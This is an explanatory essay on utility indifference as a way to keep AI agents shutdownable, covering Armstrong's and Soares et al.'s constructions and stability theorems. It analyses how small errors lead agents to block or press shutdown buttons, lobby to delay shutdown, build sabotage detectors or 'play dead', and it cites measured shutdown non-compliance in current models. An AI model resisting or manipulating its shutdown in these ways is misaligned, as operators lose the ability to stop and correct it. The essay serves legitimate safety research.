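# How small errors break safety designs that rely on exact indifference

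## Why a designer would make an agent indifferent to shutdown

Utility indifference is a proposed method for keeping an artificial agent under human control. Its designer adjusts the agent's goals so that a particular event, usually a press of its shutdown button, leaves the agent neither better nor worse off by the measure it maximises. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the button or by pressing it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gave the first construction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put a version of it into a small formal model, proved what it achieves and described where it falls short. The method requires the agent's score to be exactly the same whether or not the event happens. The agents that companies now build acquire their goals through training, which is never exact, so it matters whether the method still works when the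 scores differ slightly.

### Expected utility, preference and indifference

The method belongs to expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A utility function assigns a number to each consequence, and a probability function represents how likely the agent thinks each consequence is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by the probability of that consequence. An action with a 50% chance of a utility of 10 and a 50% chance of 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that follows the theory would prefer a certain utility of 6.

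The agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility and is indifferent between two options when their expected utilities are equal. This sense of indifference is stricter than the everyday one. Someone who doesn't mind whether they get tea or coffee will often still not mind if the tea comes with a biscuit. But as Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*, when an agent is indifferent in the technical sense, improving one of the options by any amount makes the agent prefer it. A lack of preference that survives small improvements is called a preferential gap, and a single utility number per option cannot represent one. A tie is a choice in which two or more options have exactly the same expected utility.

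### The shutdown problem

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no survival instinct, because continuing to run generally lets it get more of whatever its utility function rewards. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A designer can make a simple program stop on command by adding a function that halts it when someone presses a button. This fails for an agent capable enough to edit its own code, because the agent can still achieve its goal better by continuing to run, and the halting function is an obstacle to that. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes that the designer has to change what the agent wants as well as what it does.

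Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they study shutdown as the simplest case. They start from two utility functions. The first, U_N, is the programmers' attempt to state what the agent should normally do, and it may well be wrong. The second, U_S, rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down if the programmers press a shutdown button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. Any new systems it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue U_N.

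Soares and colleagues favour indifference because it aims to remove the agent's motive for interfering with the shutdown button. They object that penalising interference leaves that motive in place, which gives the agent a reason to look for forms of interference that the wording of the penalty misses. They would rather have a system that never runs that search.

Current models sometimes keep working after an order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each model could check whether the request carried its real operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repair tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line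 tasks. Some agents confirmed that the signature was genuine but kept working, giving unfinished work as their reason. The theory would predict roughly that reason, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish what drives a model.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of the larger conclusions that people draw from such evidence. In one earlier experiment, three models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, but in follow-up work resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how the model should shut itself down. None of the tasks involved serious harm. Thorstad argues that it takes many further assumptions to conclude that agents will resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. This seems right, but it only concerns how much is at stake. The design problem is the same because operators need to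 be able to stop an agent even when there is no risk of catastrophe.

### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown goes wrong

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then either press the button or leave it, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a last action, such as shutting down or finishing its task. For each first action, the agent assigns a probability that a press will follow. The press is the trigger, the event to which the designer wants the agent to be indifferent.

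The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if no press occurs and U_S if one does. Suppose U_S assigns a fixed utility to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. After a press, the agent will shut down whatever the two values are. Before the press, however, the utility of shutting down matters a great deal, because the agent can compare it with the value of carrying on.

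A small example, used throughout, shows how. Completing its task gives the agent a utility of 10. If the agent leaves the button alone, the programmers press it with probability 0.5. The agent can also block the button, which lowers the probability of a press to 0, or press the button itself, which raises it to 1. Neither action carries a utility penalty. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three shutdown payoffs.

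| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 |

With a payoff of 4 the agent blocks the button, and with a payoff of 14 the agent presses it. Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues generalise these two rows and also cover the harder case in which interference reduces the agent's utility.

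Theorem 1 concerns an action that makes a press less likely but lowers the value of the task. It states that there is always some threshold such that, if the payoff for shutdown falls below it, the agent takes the action. The proof compares the expected utilities of interfering and of leaving the button alone. Call the payoff for shutdown c and the cost of blocking χ. Let v be what the task is worth after the agent has paid that cost, q the probability of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ the amount by which blocking raises that probability. Then

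gain from blocking = δ × (v − c) − q × χ

The first term is what the agent gains by moving probability from shutdown to the task. The second is what it loses by blocking the button even when no press was coming. However large that loss is, the first term is larger if c is low enough. If blocking lowers the payoff by 1 in the example, v is 9, δ and q are both 0.5, and the gain is positive for any c below 8. When c is 4, the agent blocks the button because its expected payoff is 9, compared with 7 if it leaves the button alone.

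Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If the payoff for shutdown is high enough, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed. The loss can deter it even less here, because an agent that is sure to be shut down never completes the task and so isn't affected by a loss that only lowers the task's value. In the example, the agent presses the button at any payoff above 10, even if pressing it would lower the task's value.

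Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that wants its own shutdown could be dangerous, because if it cannot reach the button, it could behave badly on purpose to get its programmers to press it. Thorstad leaves the requirement that an agent not try to bring about its own shutdown out of the shutdown problem, because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. Both points can hold. The problem with setting the payoff for shutdown too high is that the agent then seeks shutdown even when there is nothing to stop.

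At one payoff between the two failures, the agent has no reason to steer either way. In this simple model, Soares and colleagues set that payoff to the most utility the agent could get if no press occurred, which is 10 in the example. Their footnote says that a nearby value may be good enough if the agent loses utility by interfering, but that the value must be closer when the loss is smaller. In the example, the agent loses nothing by interfering, so the payoff must be exactly 10.

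Finding that value is the hard part, because the designer may not know, when building the agent, how much utility it will expect from its task, and the amount changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects far more utility from carrying on than from shutdown, so it has a reason to protect itself. An agent that suffers a setback may instead want someone to press the button so that it can escape the loss.

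### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong gave an earlier example of this difficulty. The makers of an AI do not fully understand its motives, so they surround it with explosives and have someone ready to detonate them. A very intelligent AI that meant to turn on its makers would first deal with the explosives or the person. If it instead valued the explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to take that extra step. Humans would then most likely still control the detonator if it did defect.

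The makers could set those two values equal directly only if they knew the value the AI assigns to defection, and if they knew that, they could remove the temptation instead. Armstrong proposes a utility function that makes the two values equal without anyone needing to know what they are.

Take an event X with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and arrange for outcome 1 to set off the explosives. Now sort all the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that the worlds in a group share the same history up to X. Each group splits into a set E1, where X comes out as 1, and a set E0, where it comes out as 0. If u is the AI's original utility function, write U(E1) for the average of u over the worlds in E1, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E0) for the same average over E0. The new utility function v agrees with u everywhere except in E1, where

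v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Averaging the first term on the right over E1 gives U(E1), which cancels the second term and leaves U(E0). Both outcomes therefore have the same expected utility, so the agent is indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other.

Suppose E1 contains two equally likely worlds worth 1 and 3, and the worlds in E0 average 10. The average over E1 is 2, so the correction is −2 + 10, or 8. Adding it makes the two worlds worth 9 and 11, which average 10. The agent still prefers the second world to the first by the same amount. The approach is possible because, as Arbital explains, adding a constant to a utility function does not change which outcomes an agent prefers. A designer can therefore raise or lower the value of everything that follows the trigger by the same amount without changing what the agent will then want to do.

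### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues carry this correction over to the three-step model. If no press occurs, the agent's utility is U_N. If a press does occur, it is U_S plus an amount f(a), which depends only on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

Here E( ) is the agent's own expectation, given whatever follows the bar. The compensation term, f(a), has two parts. The first adds what the agent would have expected to achieve without the press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second subtracts what the agent expects to gain from U_S, so that it has no reason to cause a press either.

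The definition looks circular because what the agent expects from U_S depends on what it will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. Soares and colleagues resolve this by noting that f depends only on the first action. By the time the agent picks its last action, f is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. After a press, the agent therefore shuts down, because that is what U_S ranks highest. The same argument proves Theorem 3, which states that after a press the agent acts just as an agent with utility function U_S would.

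Theorem 4 is the central result. Take any two first actions. If the agent expects more U_N from one of them, assuming no press, then it prefers that one, whatever the two actions do to the probability of a press. To see why, write out the expected utility of an action in two parts:

P(no press) × E(U_N | no press, a) + P(press) × ( E(U_S | press, a) + f(a) )

When we substitute the definition of f(a) into the second bracket, the two expectations of U_S cancel, leaving E(U_N | no press, a), which is also in the first part. Both probabilities now multiply this quantity, and since they add up to 1, the expected utility of the action is E(U_N | no press, a).

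The probability that someone will press the button no longer affects the agent's choices. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent would not give up any U_N, however little, to change that probability. They restate this result in Theorem 5 as a description of behaviour. Until the agent observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent with utility function U_N that is certain nobody will press it. If nobody does, it continues to act that way.

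In the running example, suppose U_S makes shutdown worth 2. The compensation term is then 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10. Blocking the button leaves the agent with its task, which is worth 10. Pressing the button is worth 2 + 8 = 10. If blocking the button reduced the agent's utility by 0.1, blocking would be worth 9.9 and the agent would not do it, as Theorem 4 requires.

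If the agent makes a press certain, no worlds without a press remain to average over, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong warned about this case and advised tying the construction to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent cannot work out in advance. The button in the example does not depend on such an event, so it is simplest to read its probabilities of 0 and 1 as limits. The task is then still worth 10, and shutdown still worth 2, in a branch that the agent considers almost impossible.

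Theorem 4 ranks actions only when they differ in expected U_N. When interference does not lower expected U_N, all three actions are worth 10, and the theorem does not determine which one the agent takes. The construction also does not meet every one of the five requirements. Soares and colleagues show that the agent can still gain by linking a button press to bad news, and that it will give up nothing to make the systems it builds obey the button.

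### Two ways to make a tie

A designer can create the same tie, with all three options worth 10, in two ways. One is to work out what the task is worth and write the number 10 into the agent as the payoff for shutdown. The other is to write in the formula for f and let the agent fill in the numbers. As long as nothing changes, both agents face the same tie.

Now let the first agent win its lottery, so that the task is worth 30. With shutdown still at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and blocking it is worth 30, and the agent blocks it. For the agent with the formula, the compensation term rises from 8 to 28, and all three actions are worth 30. (In a longer problem with many steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, which Soares and colleagues set aside for simplicity.)

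The formula adjusts for mistakes in the same way. Suppose the designer meant the task to be worth 10, but training leaves the agent believing it is worth 13. The compensation term becomes 11, and every action is worth 13. The agent is wrong about the task but still indifferent to the button. This is a structural tie, meaning that the way the agent computes its utilities enforces it, so an error common to both sides cancels.

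The cancellation depends on whose estimates are used to calculate the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalise compensation to agents that switch from one reward function to another. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives the most it could still have expected under the old reward, minus what it expects under the new one. One of their examples is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone who wears one. Without compensation, it gives everybody a wristband, because its expected reward is 0.99, against about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. With compensation, future drink sales no longer give it a reason to hand out the extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designer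 must do the calculation in the agent's model. The agent would not be indifferent if the compensation were correct about the world but didn't match the agent's beliefs.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) compares two ways of rewarding shutdown in a small game where the AI system has a one in ten chance of starting with a faulty reward function. If the designer attaches a large fixed reward to shutdown, the system shuts down whether or not its reward function is faulty, so its owners get no value from it. If the reward for shutdown instead equals what the system estimates it would otherwise have received, the owners can benefit overall, provided that avoiding the shutdown button slightly reduces the system's reward. Carey calls this arrangement brittle because the result reverses if avoiding the button slightly increases that reward.

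A structural tie is therefore the better of the two, and any fair test of indifference has to include it. But it does not protect against an error that enters only one side of the comparison, because that error does not cancel. Such an error could arise, for example, if one learned component estimated the value of the task and another, trained separately, estimated the compensation.

### Three kinds of perturbation

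*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes exact equality between a short life and a long one as a "knife edge" that designers will rarely hit. We can examine this claim by perturbing the problem, or changing it slightly, to see whether the agent's behaviour also changes slightly or changes all at once. The running example has three natural places to do this.

The payoffs can be wrong. The agent might value shutdown at 9.9 or 10.1 after compensation, when the design calls for 10.

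The agent can also make mistakes in carrying out its decisions. It may decide to leave the button alone but, with some small probability, block or press it anyway. The people operating the button can make the same kind of mistake.

Finally, the payoffs can contain private noise. Each copy of the agent might attach its own tiny random bonus or penalty to each of the three actions. The copy acts on these amounts, but the designer cannot see them and knows at most their distribution.

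## Calculating what a small error in the utilities does

Suppose a designer uses the compensation term of Soares and colleagues, but the agent receives a slightly wrong amount. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a) + e, where e is the error. The agent gets too little utility from shutdown if e is negative and too much if e is positive.

Write v(a) for E(U_N | no press, a), which is what the agent expects from its task if nobody presses the button. Without the error, an action is worth v(a) whether or not a press follows. With the error, it is worth v(a) + e if a press follows, so its expected utility is

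P(no press) × v(a) + P(press) × (v(a) + e) = v(a) + e × P(press)

The error makes the agent's decision depend on the probability of a press, a dependence that Theorem 4 had removed. The agent now has a reason to make a press more likely if e is positive and less likely if e is negative.

### When tampering pays

Tampering with the button changes the probability of a press, and it may also lower the value of the task. Call that loss the cost. Subtracting the expected utility of leaving the button alone from that of tampering gives

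gain from tampering = e × (change in the probability of a press) − cost

The agent tampers when the gain is positive. In the running example, blocking lowers the probability of a press by 0.5. With an error of −0.1, it therefore gains 0.05 before costs, and the agent blocks the button at any cost below 0.05. With an error of +0.1, it presses the button at any cost below 0.05. If tampering is free, the three actions have these expected utilities:

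| Error in the compensation | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.95 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +0.1 | 10.05 | 10 | 10.1 |

The differences are small, but an agent that maximises expected utility acts on any difference. Thornley has proved that an agent that even slightly prefers the button to stay unpressed reliably prevents it from being pressed. Thorstad sets out the theorem's six assumptions. One is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about whether it has done so. In the formula, this assumption sets the utility lost through the manipulation itself to zero. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption.

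The gain also depends on how often people use the button. Suppose they press it one time in a hundred. Blocking the button then lowers the probability of a press by 0.01, so an error of −0.1 makes blocking worth 0.001. If the agent presses the button itself, the probability rises by 0.99, so an error of +0.1 makes pressing worth 0.099. For errors of the same size, the agent therefore gains about a hundred times as much from pressing the button as from blocking it.

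The formula assumes that the compensation falls when tampering lowers the task's value, as f(a) does. A fixed shutdown payoff does not fall, so, as with Theorem 2, damage to the task does not deter an agent that is sure to be shut down.

### How much error a cost can absorb

Rearranging the formula gives the margin. The agent leaves the button alone as long as the size of the error is less than the utility it would lose by tampering, divided by the change in the probability of a press. In the running example, a loss of 1 allows an error of up to 2 in either direction, a loss of 0.1 allows 0.2, and a loss of 0.01 allows 0.02. If the agent loses no utility by tampering, the margin is zero.

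This is the arithmetic behind the footnote in which Soares and colleagues allow for approximate compensation when manipulation would reduce the agent's utility. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) says utility indifference relies on a "carefully tuned compensatory reward". The precision required depends on the least utility the agent would have to give up to tamper.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested this kind of tuning in a simulator. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and perfectly predicts the results of its actions. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, for a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, for a reward of 1 each. After six steps, the public presses a button to end petrol car production, and from then on the reward for each new petrol car is -2. The agent can also build one fewer car in a step to lobby for an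 earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later press.

Holtman then varied the utility of each electric car made after the press. At 2.0, which matches the petrol car it replaces, the agent does not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies to bring it forward. Increments of 0.5 are too coarse to show how small a mismatch leads to lobbying, but we can estimate it. Lobbying once means making one fewer car, a loss of 2, and at the strength Holtman used, it moves the press by at most one step, which affects ten cars. If the mismatch were less than 0.2 per car, the agent would therefore lose more by lobbying than it gained.

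A designer can widen the margin by making interference harder. Holtman suggests a stop button in which an operations centre keeps sending signed permission to continue, and the agent's hardware treats a missing message as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to steal the key. This should help, but a more capable agent may find an easier way to interfere, which would shrink the margin.

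### Why the action can jump when the value does not

The best value the agent can achieve changes continuously with the error. In the running example, with free tampering, it is 10 when the error e is negative and 10 + e when e is positive. Raising the error from −0.001 to +0.001 increases this value by only 0.001, but the agent switches from blocking the button to pressing it, and the probability of shutdown goes from 0 to 1.

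The best value is the highest of three numbers, so if none of them moves by more than 0.001, the best value cannot either. But even a tiny movement can change which of the three is highest. Someone who monitored only the agent's score would see almost no change when the agent switched.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an even simpler case. An agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. A small change in c matters only near zero, where it can reverse the direction the agent should go. A small change in the environment can also change what an agent should do. For example, an agent that is barely faster than a treadmill may need a different plan if the treadmill speeds up slightly.

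*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats the general case of agents that collect rewards over many steps. Such agents usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If no reward changes by more than some amount d, the value of taking any action and acting optimally afterwards changes by at most d / (1 − γ). This limit is ten times d when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times d when γ is 0.99. Tiny errors at each step can therefore add up to a much larger error in the value of a whole plan, but never more than this limit.

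The set of best actions is less stable. A small enough change in the rewards can remove actions from a tie, but it cannot make a clearly worse action one of the best. In the running example, a tiny error can lead the agent to block or press the button because both were already among its best options. It cannot lead the agent to choose an action worth only 9.

Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a common addition to training, removes the jump. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, so the probability of each action rises smoothly with its value. If the bonus has a weight of 1 in the running example, an agent facing an exact tie takes each of the three actions a third of the time. An error of −0.1 raises the probability of blocking only from 33% to 35%, but the agent interferes with the button two thirds of the time with or without the error.

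### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If a mistake in the agent's utilities affects both sides of a structural tie equally, it cancels and adds nothing to e, however large it is. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, work through the algebra for an agent that has only an approximation of the true utility function.

The clearest example of an error that does not cancel is a compensation term that is out of date or trained separately. Suppose one learned component estimates the value of the task and another supplies the compensation. In the running example, they start at 10 and 8, and shutdown is worth 2 before compensation. As the agent makes progress, the first estimate rises to 10.5 but the second stays at 8. Shutdown is now worth 0.5 too little, so the agent will block the button if doing so uses up less than 0.25 units of utility. Even if both components are up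 to date, their errors may not match. If each is typically off by 0.1, independently of the other, the gap between them is typically about 0.14.

Holtman's simulator shows the effects of several of these errors. The agent calculates the full correction for itself when the button is pressed, and with that correction it never lobbies, even when a single lobbying action can move the press by five steps. Holtman then multiplied the correction by 0.9 so that the agent would take some account of what happens after the press and not build assistants that nobody could stop. The agent avoided building them but began to lobby a little. In the running example, the same scaling would cut the compensation from 8 to 7.2, an error of −0.8, and the agent would block the button if doing so reduced its expected utility by less than 0.4.

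Another version calculates the correction from the moment just before the press, so it counts the agent's last action again. If the agent spent that action lobbying for an earlier press, the action produced nine petrol cars. The normal reward function values them at +18 and the post-press one at −18, so the agent gets the difference, 36, as an unearned bonus. Because the agent discounts the future, it wants this bonus early. When its lobbying is weak, the bonus does not make up for what the agent loses by lobbying, so the margin protects the design and the agent leaves the press alone. The margin fails when the lobbying is strong, and the agent brings the press forward.

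The compensation also depends on conditional estimates, and the formula is undefined when the agent is certain that a press is coming. Holtman's simulator used zero in that case, and the agent went back to lobbying for delay. Holtman notes that no other constant would have restored the balance.

The arrangement that Carey calls brittle makes its estimate too late, after the agent has reached the state where someone can press the button. This can give the agent a reason to avoid that state. Carey suggests matching the compensating utility to the utility the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

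Rounding is the smallest source of error, and no computer avoids it entirely. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so two sums that should be equal may differ. In a few runs of the first version of Holtman's simulator, the button press came one step later than it would have with exact arithmetic. Holtman attributes this to floating-point inaccuracies and handled them better in the second version. It is unclear from the paper whether the rounding changed the agent's choices or only the simulated timing of the press, but in either case an error far too small to matter for the value of a plan delayed the press by a whole step.

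A mismatch this small does no harm if the agent would lose more utility by exploiting it than it would gain. Holtman relies on this to deal with a flaw in the full correction. The agent can gain by building a device that detects which reward function it is running and sabotages electric car production if it finds the post-press one. The device only has to work in the hypothetical future the agent uses to calculate its compensation, where it lowers the amount to subtract. Holtman's first remedy is to shield the agent's hardware and surround it with noise, so that any detector would make almost no difference. The two sides of the calculation then differ by less than the utility the agent would lose by building a detector.

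### Choosing among many options

Even in a structural tie, errors cancel only within a single action. If the agent overestimates what the task is worth after blocking the button, that raises the value it assigns to blocking, whether or not a press follows, but not the value it assigns to leaving the button alone. The agent will therefore prefer to block if it overrates the task more after blocking than after leaving the button alone, and the difference exceeds the utility it loses by blocking.

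Small errors become a bigger problem as the number of options grows. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good options and misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. It will pick the option that looks best, which tends to be the one it overrates most. On average, it overrates its choice by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. The figure is about 1.5 with ten options and about 3.2 with a thousand.

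Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or tamper with it in one or more ways. Each way of tampering has a utility 0.1 lower than leaving the button alone, and the agent's estimate of each option's utility has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If there is only one way to tamper, the agent leaves the button alone about 76% of the time. If there are 99 ways, each with the same utility and the same standard deviation of error, it does so only about 8% of the time.

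Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent misjudges all forms of tampering in the same way, having more of them to choose from matters less. But a margin that is safe for one comparison can still be far too small for an agent that searches through thousands of plans. Holtman warns that a powerful agent with an imperfect model of the world has an incentive to find and exploit the places where its predictions are wrong, unless it discounts plans whose outcomes are uncertain. With the sabotage device, for example, shielding might make a working detector impossible, but an agent with a flawed understanding of physics could still build one because it wrongly believed it would work.

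### Stability theorems for shutdown

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask when an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a slightly different one. They model each setting as a Markov decision process, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states, and each move depends on its action and on chance. Some states count as shutdown, and an agent that enters one can never leave. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

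Their first theorem covers agents that are close to optimal. If every policy in one setting whose value is within some amount ε of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, then in any setting close enough to the first, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. By their measure, two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. Two settings are close if every state in one has a close counterpart in the other.

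The proof uses ε as a margin. If the old and new settings are similar enough, a policy within ε/2 of the best in the new setting is within ε of the best in the old one. It therefore reaches shutdown quickly in the old setting, and the slightly different transition probabilities in the new setting delay shutdown by at most one step.

The theorem applies only to agents for which avoiding shutdown is clearly worse than allowing it, so it does not cover a design based on exact indifference. When blocking the button does not lower the agent's utility, a policy that blocks it and never shuts down is exactly as good as one that leaves it alone. The blocking policy is therefore within ε of the best policy, however small ε is.

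The theorem also requires that no other state in the new setting closely resembles shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with a case they call "playing dead". They take a safe setting and add a state that is like shutdown, except that one action gives the agent a tiny reward and a tiny chance, δ, of returning to activity. They then redirect every path that led to shutdown to this new state. However small they make the change, no near-optimal policy in the new setting ever reaches real shutdown.

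Such an agent would look safe to an observer for a long time, because it behaves as before, enters the new state and stays there. If δ is 0.001, it waits 1,000 steps on average before becoming active again. The difference at any one step is negligible, but the agent can keep trying until it gets out. Gunter and colleagues compare this with digital organisms that behaved very similarly in evolution experiments.

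Their second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. It treats the model's internal representation of its input as the state and the next token as the action. A small change in the input then changes the probabilities of the model's outputs only slightly, so there is no sudden switch of the kind that an optimiser makes at a tie. The probability of eventually reaching shutdown can jump up after a small change, but it cannot jump down. For small enough changes, it falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

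(1 / (1 − λ)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

Here λ measures how long the agent tends to run before it shuts down, with values closer to 1 meaning longer. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 6 when λ is 0.5, 110 when it is 0.9, and 10,100 when it is 0.99. For an agent that runs for a long time, even a change of 0.001 could be too large for the bound to give a useful limit. The measure of change also sums differences over all states and actions, and a language model has an enormous number of states.

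Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. Their definition of safety is also weak. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and then allows it still counts as safe, as does one that has a 1 in N chance of shutting down at every step, whatever it does in the meantime. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from real use, which moves its internal representations of the two further apart and makes the second theorem less useful.

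The second theorem also assumes a fixed policy. It bounds what a trained model will do when its inputs change slightly, but the bound does not apply to the new policy produced by further training on slightly different rewards.

Nobody appears to have extended these theorems to agents that are indifferent by design. The closest later work is Xu's, which studies changes in the reward instead of the setting and applies the results to reasoning and instruction-following in language models. It covers the case that Gunter and colleagues' first theorem leaves out, where several very different policies are equally good and a small change in the reward can decide between them.

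## Checking how rare the tie is and which way it tends to break

A tiny error can turn a tie into a reason to tamper, so a designer will want to know how likely training is to produce an exact tie, and what the agent will probably do if it doesn't. The chance of an exact tie has a fairly clean mathematical answer, but the direction of a miss depends on what learned errors are like, and people know much less about that.

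### Generic payoffs

Suppose a decision can end in k outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so we can picture it as a point in a space with k dimensions. A statement about utility functions is generic if it is true at every point except on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a line on a page has no area.

Take two options, A and B, which give outcome i the probabilities p_i and q_i. If u_i is the utility of outcome i, the options tie when

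(p_1 − q_1) × u_1 + (p_2 − q_2) × u_2 + … + (p_k − q_k) × u_k = 0

If the options differ in any of their probabilities, the condition for a tie is a single linear equation, and its solutions form a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The slice has no volume, so a utility function drawn from a distribution with a probability density, such as a normal distribution, has zero probability of lying on it. This remains true with more options to compare, because a finite number of slices still has no volume.

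In the running example, a tie occurs only when the task is worth exactly as much as shutdown after compensation. If the two values were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 20, the chance of an exact tie would be zero, and the chance of a gap smaller than 0.1 would be about 1%.

Strict preferences withstand small errors better than exact indifference does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the fact that if an agent prefers one option to another by a margin of δ, it will still prefer that option after any change of less than δ/2 in the utility of each outcome.

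The argument that ties are rare assumes that each payoff can vary independently, which is not true in a structural tie. An error that shifts both payoffs equally leaves them tied. Ties still form a line with no area in the plane of possible payoffs, but that doesn't matter if the errors that occur can't break the tie. The rarity of a tie is therefore a reason to distrust it only if training can produce errors that affect one payoff alone.

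A tie also survives if two actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, because every term in the equation is then zero. If nobody is ever going to press the button and blocking it uses no resources, the agent is indifferent to blocking it whatever it values.

### How many ties a useful agent can have

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without treating utilities as random, or even assuming that the agent has numerical utilities. The Second Theorem in *The shutdown problem* makes three assumptions about the agent's preferences:

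- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. This rules out preferential gaps.
- Option Set Independence: the agent's ranking of X and Y does not depend on which other options are available.

Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. The theorem states that if it prefers some option to X, it also prefers that option to Y, and if it prefers X to some option, it also prefers Y to that option. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

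To prove this, suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. Since its preferences are complete, it is indifferent between them and ranks each at least as high as the other. Let X+ be something it prefers to X. It ranks X+ at least as high as X, and X at least as high as Y, so by transitivity it ranks X+ at least as high as Y. If it also ranked Y at least as high as X+, transitivity would put X at least as high as X+, which contradicts its preference for X+ over X. It therefore prefers X+ to Y. The other cases work the same way.

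Thornley applies this to an agent that can have a short life or a long one and can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the short life with 3 facts ties with the long life with 3, then by the theorem the agent must prefer the long life with 4 to the short life with 3, because it prefers the long life with 4 to the long life with 3. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so there are at most 6 ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

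The share of ties shrinks as the agent's goal becomes more finely graded. With 100 levels of success, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs can tie, or 1%. A designer could try to place ties where they matter, for instance by making the agent care only about how many facts it discovers, but a short life would then tie with a long one only if both produced the same number. An early shutdown usually means fewer discoveries, so the agent is more likely to face a choice between, say, 2 facts and 4.

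Thornley grants that the example is too neat, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. Still, an agent with many preferences among lives of the same length will also have many preferences between lives of different lengths.

### From a preference to an attempt

A preference about the button does harm only if the agent acts on it, and Thornley's First Theorem gives six conditions under which it will. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press. The conditions include Transitivity, Option Set Independence and the assumption, already mentioned, that only the results of interfering matter to the agent. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, prefer higher chances of outcomes it prefers, and stay indifferent when probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between.

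Say the probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.4 if it tries to prevent a press. The agent then compares a 50% chance of staying on with a 60% chance. If it prefers staying on, it prefers the 60% chance, so it tries to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers shutdown tries to cause a press. This holds however weak the preference is and however small the change in probability.

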